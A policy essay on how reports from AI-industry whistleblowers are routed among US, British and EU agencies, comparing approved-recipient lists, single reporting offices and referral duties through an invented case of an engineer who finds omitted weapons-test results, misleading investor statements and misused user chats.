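# Routing AI whistleblower reports across multiple government agencies

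## Why one AI safety report can concern several agencies

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of danger or wrongdoing by someone who learned of it at work. In the AI industry, potential whistleblowers are mostly engineers, safety researchers and contractors at the companies that build the largest models. Governments depend heavily on them. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that employees are far better able than regulators to detect risks in a technology that few outsiders understand.

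In the United States, Britain and the European Union, no single agency has power over everything that can go wrong at an AI company. Securities regulators police what companies tell investors, data protection authorities police the use of personal information, and consumer agencies pursue deceptive claims. A few new bodies, such as the European Commission's AI Office, supervise AI models themselves. The same facts can therefore concern several agencies, though some of them may fall outside every agency's authority. Routing means getting a worker's information to a body that can act on it, in time and in full, without the worker losing legal protection.

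### Reports and retaliation complaints

A report, or disclosure, is information about a danger or wrongdoing that a worker gives to someone able to act on it. Legal definitions are often narrower. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers across the EU, defines a report as a communication of "information on breaches" of certain EU laws. This includes reasonable suspicions and breaches that are very likely to happen, but not dangers that no EU rule covers.

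The recipient is the body or official to whom the worker reports. An agency's remit is the range of subjects on which it has legal power to act. An agency makes a referral when it sends all or part of a report to another agency. In signposting, the agency only tells the worker whom to contact instead, and the worker has to start again.

A worker who reports a danger usually wants the government to act, for instance by inspecting the model, demanding documents or fining the company. If the employer then fires or demotes the worker for speaking up, the worker will also want a remedy, and the claim for one, called a retaliation complaint, often goes to a different body. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an overview from the legal research institute LawAI, describes the usual remedies as compensation or reinstatement. Under most US federal statutes that protect whistleblowers in particular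 industries, the worker can seek these remedies from a branch of the Department of Labor or from a federal court.

A retaliation claim and the safety report behind it also depend on different facts. Under California's law on advanced AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, an employee who sues over a dismissal must show that protected reporting was a contributing factor. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can settle both questions without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Because the law protects a reasonable belief, the employee can win even if the model turns out to be harmless. A regulator can also fine the developer while the employee who reported the problem stays out of work.

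### An invented example

The following case is invented. An engineer in California tests models for safety at a large AI developer with customers in Britain and the EU. Shortly before the release of a new model, the engineer discovers three things:

- (a) The company's published safety document omits test results showing that the model gives useful help with weapons.
- (b) Executives have told investors that the model passed the tests.
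- (c) The test data contains private chats of British and EU users.

Part (a) falls most naturally to California's Attorney General. Under SB 53, a developer of the most powerful ("frontier") models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

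Whether the omission is a violation depends on details that the engineer may not know. Expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Help with conventional explosives falls outside the definition. The company may also redact its documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, if it describes the redactions and justifies them as far as those concerns allow. The omission therefore looks like a breach if the company dropped the results without saying so, but may not be one if it properly noted the redaction.

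If the company offers the model in the EU, part (a) may also concern the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

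Part (b) may concern the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory from a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, lists matters that the SEC's whistleblower programme might cover, including failure to disclose major risks to investors and large discrepancies between what a company says publicly and what it knows internally. This is a campaign group's reading, not an SEC ruling, and much would depend on whether the tests mattered to investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be interested in the safety document if customers relied on it, or in the chats if the company had promised to keep them private.

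Part (c) belongs to data protection authorities. EU whistleblower law covers privacy and personal data, and it requires each member state to name "competent authorities" to receive such reports and follow them up. Britain, outside the EU, has its own data protection law and regulator, so the same chats could lead to inquiries in both London and an EU capital.

Even if the company had published every result, told investors the truth and removed the chats, it would still be about to sell a model that helps people to make weapons, and that may break no law. LawAI gives a similar case, in which a company releases a model even though internal tests show that the model is extremely effective at helping to make biological weapons once a user has got round its safeguards. Under SB 53, whether such a release is legal depends largely on what the company has promised. A large developer must publish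 a framework for managing catastrophic risk and faces a penalty for failing to follow it, but the release may be legal if the framework is worded loosely enough to allow it.

SB 53 now legally protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if their company has broken no law. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from early 2026, found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

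### Four ways routing fails

The engineer has to choose a recipient before knowing most of this. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes an insider at a frontier AI company who wanted a dedicated channel where a person could "feel certain" that sharing information was authorised and appropriate. Without that certainty, a report can go wrong in at least four ways.

**The report reaches a body without power.** If the engineer sends everything to the SEC, its staff can pursue the statement to investors but cannot order changes to the model. LawAI found that California's Office of Emergency Services also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to it. Agencies also need the knowledge to use their legal powers. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI reports to have access to technical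 experts, because otherwise it may be unable to judge what it has received.

A worker can choose the right agency and still use the wrong form, because the AI Office runs two online reporting tools. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the public and requires complainants to identify themselves. It does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. It also excludes breaches of other EU laws and of national laws, which rules out part (c) as a privacy matter. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models. The complaint tool would not cover an engineer's report about the missing weapons results, even though the AI Office is the right agency to receive it.

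**Each agency may assume that another is acting.** According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcing the AI Act. Responsibility is divided even more widely in the invented case, where SEC officials might regard the weapons results as California's business while California waits for a federal inquiry with more money and staff. The usual precautions are to name a lead agency to coordinate the response and to sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how agencies share information and divide work. Shared powers make it possible for officials to wait for one another, but how often they do is an empirical question, and agencies that divide the work clearly may have no trouble.

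**A report can reach other agencies late or incomplete.** Under SB 53, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services "may" pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The Legislature set no deadline for this, although it gave developers 15 days to report their own critical safety incidents. The list includes no foreign regulators, so California officials have no stated way to send part (c) to Europe. Officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing anything on, which gives them a reason to remove technical detail.

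Missing detail matters here because the parts of the report depend on one another. The statement to investors is false only if the model failed its tests, and the proof is in the test results in part (a). An official who divides the file by remit, sending the investor presentation to the SEC and keeping the test results in California, sends the SEC an allegation without its evidence. Delay can do as much harm, because a referral that takes two months is of little use if the model goes on sale in two weeks.

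**A worker can lose protection by choosing the wrong recipient.** SB 53 protects a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who warns the Attorney General or a federal authority of a catastrophic danger. It does not extend this protection to warnings sent to the Office of Emergency Services. LawAI calls this perhaps unusual, but notes that employees can still report violations of law to the office under an older California statute. The engineer who takes the weapons results there is therefore protected only with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, while the danger alone would be enough for a report to the Attorney General.

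Reporting abroad adds to the difficulty. A California employee may use the AI Office's whistleblower channel but gains no EU protection against retaliation, which AIWI explains covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. The employee might qualify for protection through the SEC if the information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure. Disclosing trade secrets is another risk. A federal law that LawAI describes gives a person immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a "Federal, State, or local government official" or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. On its face, this does not cover disclosures to officials in Brussels or London, or disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. If the engineer sent the same test file to California's Attorney General and to the AI Office,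 the immunity might cover only the disclosure to the Attorney General.

### The competing designs

Legislators have tried or proposed four main answers.

- **A list of approved recipients.** The government names the bodies that may receive reports on each subject, as Britain does with its "prescribed persons", and the worker picks from the list.
- **A single office for AI reports.** One specialised office or hotline takes in reports about AI, so that the worker need not work out which agency has power over which part.
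- **Protection whichever agency the worker tells.** The law attaches protection to the content of the report and accepts a wide range of recipients; the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a Senate bill, takes this approach, though Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that it leaves out violations of state law and want Congress to add state regulators as recipients.
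- **A duty to pass reports on.** An agency that receives a report outside its remit must send it to the right one, as the European Parliament and Council require of authorities in the member states; where the mistake also costs the worker no protection, this is a no-wrong-door rule.

A government can combine these designs. The AI Office is a single office for reports about AI models. According to AIWI, it also refers cases outside its scope to the appropriate channels in the member states.

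## Lists of approved recipients

Britain has named approved recipients in law since 1999. A government minister makes an order that lists each recipient and the matters workers may report to it, and Parliament can object to the order. Each recipient is legally called a "prescribed person", though most are organisations. According to the National Audit Office's *The role of prescribed persons* (2015), the list then had 64 prescribed persons, plus 468 local authorities and all members of Parliament (MPs).

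### The case for a list

The main argument for a list is that the government can choose recipients who are able to act, though a list also saves the worker some research. The department in charge of the list told the National Audit Office that before adding a body it considers the body's legal powers and the recipients that the sector already has, so most of those listed are regulators. At one of them, the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, staff sorted incoming concerns by risk and assigned those involving a high risk to the public to an inspector within 24 hours, which a journalist could not have done.

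Agencies that receive reports need knowledge as much as power. The auditors surveyed 190 staff at five prescribed persons and found that 99% of those trained to handle whistleblowers felt confident doing so, compared with 79% of those without training. The survey measured confidence, not competence, and did not cover AI. Still, a government that wants trained people to receive reports about dangerous models can train them far more easily at a few agencies than at all of them.

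A short list also limits how many people hold sensitive material. The test results in the hypothetical case may include the prompts that got the model to help with weapons, and leaking those prompts would itself be dangerous. If the law names only two or three recipients, the government can give them secure storage and staff with security clearance, and the company has less reason to fight the report as a breach of its trade secrets. Britain gets little of this benefit because its list includes several hundred MPs.

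Once the law names a recipient, the public can also ask what it did with the reports it received. *Whistleblowing*, the British government's April 2026 guidance for prescribed persons, describes the annual report that most of them must publish, which states how many disclosures the body received, in how many cases it decided to take further action, what it did, and how the information affected its work. These figures are limited because each body counts only disclosures within its own remit, which leaves out reports from workers who chose the wrong body, and it may count sending a report to another agency as further action. The National Audit Office also found that prescribed persons had no duty to investigate every concern or to tell the worker the outcome.

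### The test in section 43F

Under section 43F of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, a worker who reports to a recipient on the list can seek a remedy from an employment tribunal if the report meets the section's conditions and the employer retaliates. The tribunal applies those conditions after the report is made, so the worker has to guess beforehand whether a judge will accept the choice of recipient.

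The Act protects a report only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, damage to the environment and danger to someone's health or safety. The danger need not break any law, which makes British law broader than the EU directive in this respect. But the wrongdoing must have happened, be happening or be likely to happen, so a report from an engineer who thinks a catastrophe is possible but improbable may not qualify.

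Section 43F then adds three conditions:

1. The recipient is on the list. This is a question of fact, and an honest belief that a body is on the list does not help the worker if it is not.
2. The worker reasonably believes that the matter falls within the description that the order gives for that recipient. The belief may be mistaken, as long as it is reasonable.
3. The worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true. A worker who tells only the employer does not have to meet this condition.

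*The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, which ministers have amended many times, sets out the descriptions in a two-column schedule. The Information Commissioner's entry, for instance, covers compliance with data protection and freedom of information law. An engineer who reports the misuse of private chats to the Commissioner easily meets the second condition. An engineer who takes the same report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, might still meet it if it was reasonable to think that Ofcom dealt with such matters. If the engineer reports to a body that is not on the list, section 43F does not protect the disclosure, even if the choice was sensible.

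### Telling anyone else

A worker who goes outside the list needs to show much more. Under the government's *Whistleblowing* guidance, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. One of the following must also apply:

- The worker reasonably believes that telling the employer or a prescribed person would lead to retaliation.
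- There is no prescribed person for the matter, and the worker reasonably believes that someone will destroy or conceal evidence if the employer hears of it.
- The worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or to a prescribed person.
- The failure is "exceptionally serious". The Act does not define the phrase, and a tribunal decides case by case.

These conditions apply to reports to public agencies that are not on the list, as well as to tips to newspapers. Until June 2026, they affected solicitors in England and Wales, who had a professional duty to report misconduct to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which was not yet a prescribed person. *SRA to join the prescribed persons list*, a commentary by the law firm Howard Kennedy written shortly before the change, explains that solicitors who went straight to the SRA had to satisfy extra conditions,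 such as showing a genuine risk that their firm would destroy evidence. The commentary says this had arguably made some solicitors reluctant to report.

### The dock worker

The National Audit Office used a hypothetical dock worker to show how arbitrarily the list can exclude agencies. The worker sees a colleague storing explosives improperly and could reasonably report it to the police, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency or the Health and Safety Executive, any of which could investigate. According to the auditors, only the Health and Safety Executive was a prescribed person, so the worker could rely on section 43F after retaliation only if the report went there. Many people would call the police instead, and would then have to argue their case under the harder conditions.

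The auditors may have read the law too strictly. The original 2014 Order listed the Secretary of State for Transport for merchant shipping law, including maritime safety, and the coastguard agency is part of that minister's department. A tribunal might have accepted a report to the agency as a report to the minister if the worker reasonably saw the explosives as a matter of maritime safety. The list also included MPs and the local authorities that enforce health and safety law. None of this supports reporting to the police, and the list still looks hard to use, since if Parliament's auditors could miss possible recipients, so could a dock worker with no legal training.

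Real workers had similar trouble. Three whistleblowers who eventually went to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, told the auditors they had been unsure which of the many health regulators to approach. The auditors also quoted the legal scholars Ashley Savage and Richard Hyde, who thought workers were unlikely to know how the Health and Safety Executive and local authorities divide responsibility for safety.

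### How ministers change the list

Ministers can amend the list without a new Act of Parliament, and in 2023 and 2025 they did so to cover functions that authorities already had. The Online Safety Act had put Ofcom in charge of regulating social media, search engines and some other online services. The 2023 *Amendments to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* extended Ofcom's entry to cover this role, and took effect two months after the Act became law. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025* made the Treasury a recipient for financial sanctions, and extended the business secretary's entry to trade sanctions and the transport secretary's to aircraft and shipping sanctions.

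UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) filled some older gaps. Ministers signed it on 28 April, laid it before Parliament on 1 May and set it to take effect on 2 June. It changed some existing remits and added new recipients, including the SRA and the Security Industry Authority (SIA), which regulates the private security industry. The SRA (2026) explained that protection now extends to paralegals, clerks, trainees and agency workers, but only for reports of legal wrongdoing by the people and firms it regulates. The SIA (2026) gave unlicensed security work, suspected fraud and risks to public safety as examples of what workers could report. The SIA's entry will soon need widening, because in spring 2027 it is due to take on responsibility for Martyn's Law, which requires venues to prepare for terrorist attacks.

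Few workers read statutory orders, and they are more likely to read the government's web page, which has not always kept up with the law. The edition of 29 December 2023, *Whistleblowing* (2023), told workers that they must choose the correct body and gave Ofcom as its example. Yet its description of Ofcom's remit left out online safety, which ministers had added two days earlier, and video-sharing platforms, added almost a year earlier. The page's update history shows no further change to Ofcom's entry until November 2025. The government added the Treasury to the page about five weeks after the Treasury became a recipient, but posted the 2026 changes on the day they took effect. Because the order governs, not the web page, a worker who told Ofcom about an online danger in 2024 could have relied on section 43F, even though the page did not mention that Ofcom's remit covered online safety.

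### Applying the British list to the invented case

The engineer in the invented case works in California and could not normally use the Employment Rights Act. Suppose a colleague in the company's London office makes the same discoveries.

Part (c), the private chats in the test data, goes to the Information Commissioner. Part (b), the false statement to investors, could go to several recipients. The 2014 Order lists the Financial Conduct Authority for the functioning of financial markets and for companies subject to its listing rules, the Director of the Serious Fraud Office for serious or complex fraud, and the business secretary for "fraud, and other misconduct, in relation to companies". If the company's shares do not trade in London, the business secretary may be the safest choice. Reports to the business secretary go to the intelligence team of the Insolvency Service. This agency investigates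 company misconduct and would not normally have staff who can interpret a weapons evaluation.

The London engineer could probably include the test results in that report. Section 43F requires the failure to fall within the recipient's remit. Here the failure is the false statement, and the test results are evidence of it. So this British rule does not require a worker to split a file the way an official might when making referrals.

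Part (a), the missing weapons results, is much harder to match to a recipient. The obvious recipient is the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, or else its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither the institute nor the department's secretary of state was on the list in spring 2026. The government announced the June changes on its *Whistleblowing* page without naming the new recipients, so a worker should check the current list before ruling either out. The government added a "Cyber" heading to the page in March 2023, but that year's list included only the energy regulator and the energy secretary under it.

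Some general entries might cover the engineer's report. The Competition and Markets Authority is a recipient for reports about services that harm consumers' interests. This could include harm to customers who relied on the safety document, but would not include the danger to everyone else. The 2014 Order also lists local authorities that enforce safety law, for risks that "the activities of persons at work" create for the public. Engineers build models at work, so on a literal reading this includes a model that helps people make weapons. Local authorities enforce safety law in most offices, so the engineer would be reporting a biological weapons risk to the local council. If a tribunal thought the engineer's reading reasonable, the engineer would keep legal protection even though the council could do nothing useful with the report.

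Complaints about this gap predate the current concern with AI models. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the Department for Business and Trade, drew on 67 publications and on interviews and focus groups held in late 2023. Some whistleblowers and some of the publications noted that technology, retail, construction and manufacturing had no specific prescribed person. The researchers interviewed only 14 whistleblowers and warned that their evidence leaned towards bad experiences, so the study cannot show how many technology workers had nowhere to report. But the order itself supports the complaint, because it divides technology by subject, giving data protection to one body and communications to another, and names no recipient for the industry as a whole.

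Grant Thornton also found that three sectors (public administration, health and financial services) accounted for 96% of the disclosures that prescribed persons reported receiving. Each sector had one dominant recipient, respectively the tax authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator, although the researchers had doubts about the pensions figures. Workers may use a list more readily when a single well-known body covers their industry, but these industries are also large, and either or both factors could explain the high share of disclosures.

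The London engineer could still go to the AI Security Institute by meeting the harder conditions, which can be done in several ways. A tribunal might well regard the release of a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction as exceptionally serious. If the list contains no recipient for the matter, a reasonable fear that the company will destroy the test results would be enough. Or the engineer could tell the company first and then take the same information to the institute. All of these depend on what a tribunal later thinks was reasonable, so the engineer would lack the certainty that is supposed to be a list's main attraction.

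### California's shorter list

California's SB 53 also names recipients, but very few. It protects a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Only the Attorney General and federal authorities are outside the company.

Under SB 53, an employee may report to any of the four approved recipients if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. The Act does not tie "a federal authority" to a particular agency. An employee who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission when another federal body would have been more suitable therefore appears to keep the protection without having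 to show that the choice was reasonable, though the report may end up with an agency that cannot use it.

The four approved recipients do not include the Office of Emergency Services, although the same California law gives it a large role. The Attorney General enforces the law, while the office collects information. It receives incident reports from developers and the public, as well as developers' confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. Its incident channel is a poor fit for the invented case because a critical safety incident has already occurred, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, whereas the engineer has found a danger before release.

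From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of employees' reports, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish one on incidents. These summaries are similar to Britain's annual reports, with the advantage that readers have two documents to consult instead of dozens.

California is much stricter than Britain about who may use the list. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press, that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A software engineer outside the safety team who came across the missing weapons results could take them to the Attorney General, the right recipient, and still not be covered by SB 53 because of their job. In London the same engineer would count as a worker, as contractors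 and agency staff do, but would have the problem of finding an approved recipient.

### Can a list avoid gaps?

Critics of lists usually object that drafters cannot anticipate every danger, and that workers suffer for the omissions. Defenders of the British system can reply that the reasonable belief test protects workers who make many kinds of mistake. An engineer who takes the missing weapons results to the business secretary, believing that a misleading safety document is company misconduct, may keep protection even if a tribunal would have read the secretary's entry on the list more narrowly. The National Audit Office warned that a worker who picks the wrong prescribed person may find it harder to win, presumably because the employer can then dispute whether the belief was reasonable. The test also covers only mistakes about a listed body's remit, so it does not help the dock worker who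 rings the police.

Listing MPs as recipients solves only part of the problem. The 2014 Order lists members of the House of Commons for "any matter specified in this column", and since December 2022 it has listed members of the Scottish Parliament on the same terms. A worker who cannot tell which of several regulators is responsible can therefore go to an MP instead. But the phrase covers only matters that the order already assigns to somebody. If a danger fits no other entry, it does not fit the MPs' entry either, and the London engineer would still have to argue about the safety of "persons at work". MPs can question ministers and attract publicity, but as the National Audit Office noted, they have no regulatory role and cannot prosecute. They are also exempt from publishing annual reports on what they receive, so the argument from accountability does not apply to them.

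The strongest reply is that ministers can widen the list quickly. The 2026 Order took effect five weeks after it was signed. The long delay came before the signature. The SRA had regulated solicitors since 2007, and the SIA described its own absence from the list as a gap that it had asked the government to close. In 2015 the responsible department told the National Audit Office that it usually waited for other departments to propose names, though some bodies applied directly, and it could not give an example of a request it had refused. If that is still how it works, the AI Security Institute could probably join the list if it or its parent department asked. The institute's lack of a regulator's powers might count against it, but the order already includes the NSPCC, a children's charity that also lacks them. Listing the institute would protect an engineer who brought it the weapons results,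 and the report would reach people able to understand them, but listing would not give the institute the power to delay the release.

The National Audit Office also recommended that the department review whether every body capable of handling a concern should have prescribed status. That change would have brought in the police and the coastguard without a separate decision on each. Workers would then have to judge only whether an agency could deal with their concern, without needing to know whether a minister had named it.

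## A single office for AI reports

With a list of approved recipients, the worker has to decide which body is the right one to tell about a danger. A government can instead set up one well-known office for AI reports and have its staff work out who can act on them.

### LawAI's proposal

LawAI wants any federal law on AI whistleblowers to include a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a government office that receives reports, processes them and perhaps responds. Federal transport laws such as the Federal Railroad Safety Act similarly direct an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems.

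LawAI expects a single office to help mainly by giving people a convenient default. It assumes that many people with valuable information will stay silent unless reporting is easy, and that anything that reduces their uncertainty will bring more of them forward. With a single office, an engineer would not have to study the remits of a dozen agencies before deciding whether to report. Some insiders say they want a dedicated channel. In a survey by AIWI, one employee of a frontier AI company said it would help "normalize and institutionalize whistleblowing". AIWI chose which answers to publish and had advised the EU's AI Office on that office's own channel, so the quotations are poor evidence of how many workers would use a single office.

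A single office could also make companies less worried about their trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring an employee who knew them. Publishing details of a model's dangerous abilities could also help people who want to copy them. An office with secure systems reduces both risks. LawAI suggests that lawmakers could protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a much wider class than the catastrophic risks in SB 53. If companies objected, lawmakers could limit the protection to workers who reported to the designated office. Congress would probably have to change trade secret law too, because the existing federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law.

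The last benefit is that reports would reach people equipped to understand them. LawAI thought the office should belong to an agency that already handled sensitive information about AI security. It wrote that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, would be the natural choice if the Trump administration kept some form of the Biden administration's reporting requirements for AI developers. Those requirements rested on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The bureau had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would require quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when the order was revoked. Without regular reports from developers, the bureau would have much less of the experience that made it the natural choice.

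### Three designs under one name

"A single office" can mean at least three different things, and a worker who confuses them could lose time or legal protection.

A specialist office accepts only reports within its remit. Its staff can know the subject well and act on what they receive, but the worker still has to judge whether a report belongs there.

A clearing house accepts every report and sends each part to an agency with power over it. Workers don't have to decide which agency to contact, but the process adds a step before anyone can act. The clearing house also depends on other agencies' powers unless the law gives it its own investigators.

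An exclusive route is an office that workers must use if they want legal protection. Lawmakers can make either a specialist office or a clearing house exclusive. If a clearing house is exclusive, the engineer in the invented case can safely send it the weapons results, the statement to investors and the private chats together, but cannot safely send them anywhere else. If a specialist office is exclusive, workers have no protected place to send a report outside its remit, unless another law provides one. LawAI notes that industry would find a reporting channel more reassuring if it were the only protected one. However, a worker who reports to the wrong office also faces the worst consequences under that arrangement.

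None of the real and proposed offices below is exclusive.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened on 24 November 2025, sends reports to a specialist office. AIWI describes the office referring some reports to member states, but the European Commission's page on the tool does not mention these referrals or explain what happens to reports outside the AI Act. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A worker may therefore report a danger that breaks no rule, although the office's power to act on the report comes from the AI Act.

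The tool takes reports only about providers of general-purpose models and about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Those systems are mainly ones built by the company that made the underlying model or built into very large online platforms or search engines. An engineer at a small firm that sells recruitment software based on another company's model would probably need to report to a national authority instead. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* says more generally that the right channel depends on the type of system and the rule that the company may have broken.

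A worker who reports to the wrong office should find out fairly soon. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It should tell the worker what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. A secure inbox lets the worker answer questions anonymously.

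Suppose the engineer in California sends the AI Office all three parts.

The office exists to receive reports like part (a), about the missing weapons results, if the company offers the model in the EU. Its staff could question the company and evaluate the model themselves.

Part (b), the false statement to investors, falls outside the AI Act. If the company's shares trade in the EU, the office could refer the matter to a member state's financial regulator. If they trade only in New York, the SEC is the useful recipient, but it is not a member state channel, so the engineer would probably have to file there separately.

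Part (c), the private chats, would have to go to data protection authorities. A referral to a member state could cover the EU users but not the British ones, whose regulator is in the same position as the SEC.

Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, so an engineer who writes two weeks before the release might not learn that parts (b) and (c) went to the wrong office until the model is on sale. It would be safer to send those parts to other regulators at the start, but a single office is supposed to save the engineer that work.

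Workers in the EU have some legal protection if they make such mistakes. Reports of AI Act breaches came under the EU's whistleblower directive on 2 August 2026, and Pingen notes that reports on privacy, consumer protection and product safety could qualify earlier. AIWI interprets the rules as protecting a worker with reasonable suspicions even if the AI Office turns out to be the wrong channel. The engineer in California has only the office's promise not to share identifying information with third parties without the whistleblower's consent.

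### New York's portal

New York Attorney General Letitia James invited AI workers to use an existing portal, which her office opened in October 2019 for whistleblowers of every kind. Maimin and McGee (2019) wrote in *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* that the office especially wanted complaints about industries whose operations it considered "opaque". Users install Tor, a program that hides where an internet connection comes from. They then receive a code that lets them return to their complaint and exchange messages with the office anonymously.

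New York appealed to AI workers in September 2026. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) described the state as now "actively soliciting" their complaints. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), James's office asked any worker with relevant inside knowledge for information about how companies develop AI products, including conduct that may violate state or federal law. The alert did not name a company or an investigation.

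In November, New York Attorney General James created a specialist AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and lend technical expertise to investigations across the office.

The portal takes complaints on any subject, as a clearing house would, but behind it is a single law enforcement office with unusually wide powers. FingerLakes1.com lists the office's powers under the RAISE Act and the SHIELD Act, a state data security law, along with its civil authority over privacy, hacking, fraud and other illegal conduct, including alleged violations of some federal laws. The office may therefore be able to deal with much of a report without sending it elsewhere.

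How the new unit would handle part (a) of the invented case depends on when the company releases its model. From 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, large developers must publicly disclose their safety measures and report safety incidents quickly, and James can sue those that do not comply. If the release comes after that date, the missing weapons results would be a natural case for the unit, though a court might still have to decide whether the omission breaks the law. If it comes earlier, her lawyers would need another ground, such as fraud.

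Part (b) fits the office's authority over fraud. The same lawyers could compare the investor presentation with the test results that contradict it, which is an advantage over sending the two documents to different agencies.

Part (c) is the weakest match. The SHIELD Act requires reasonable security measures to prevent data breaches, and a company can misuse private chats as test data without suffering a breach. James's staff might find a privacy violation to pursue, but the users live in Britain and the EU, so regulators there would still need to hear about it. FingerLakes1.com mentions no arrangement for passing complaints to other agencies, so the engineer would have to report the chats to those regulators separately.

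The engineer would also have to consider whether California law protects a report to New York's Attorney General, who is not among SB 53's approved recipients. California's older whistleblower statute might apply instead, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

### The proposed British Office of the Whistleblower

The British proposal is the closest of the three to a clearing house, and it would cover every industry. An earlier House of Lords bill, UK Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill [HL]*, sets out how it might work. The bill would require ministers to make regulations under which the Office assesses disclosures, sets aside any that are frivolous, malicious or vexatious, and refers the rest to the relevant regulator.

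The Office could also conduct its own investigations in four situations, including when there is a serious or imminent risk to the public and when there is a risk that someone will conceal or destroy evidence. It could require anyone to hand over information, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. The regulations would also have to provide for powers of entry and inspection.

Workers could still report to their employer, a regulator, another public authority or anyone else it was reasonable to tell. The bill would also protect reports of things that "may occur", whereas existing law requires future wrongdoing to be likely.

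Suppose the engineer's colleague in London sends the Office the whole file. Its staff could pass part (c) to the Information Commissioner. Because the bill would let them share information with bodies abroad, they could also send it to a data protection authority in the EU. They could refer part (b) to the Financial Conduct Authority or the business secretary, and to the SEC if American investors had heard the false statement. Since one team would have the complete file, it could attach the test results to each referral as evidence. The bill would not require this, and much would depend on the standards the Office set for referrals.

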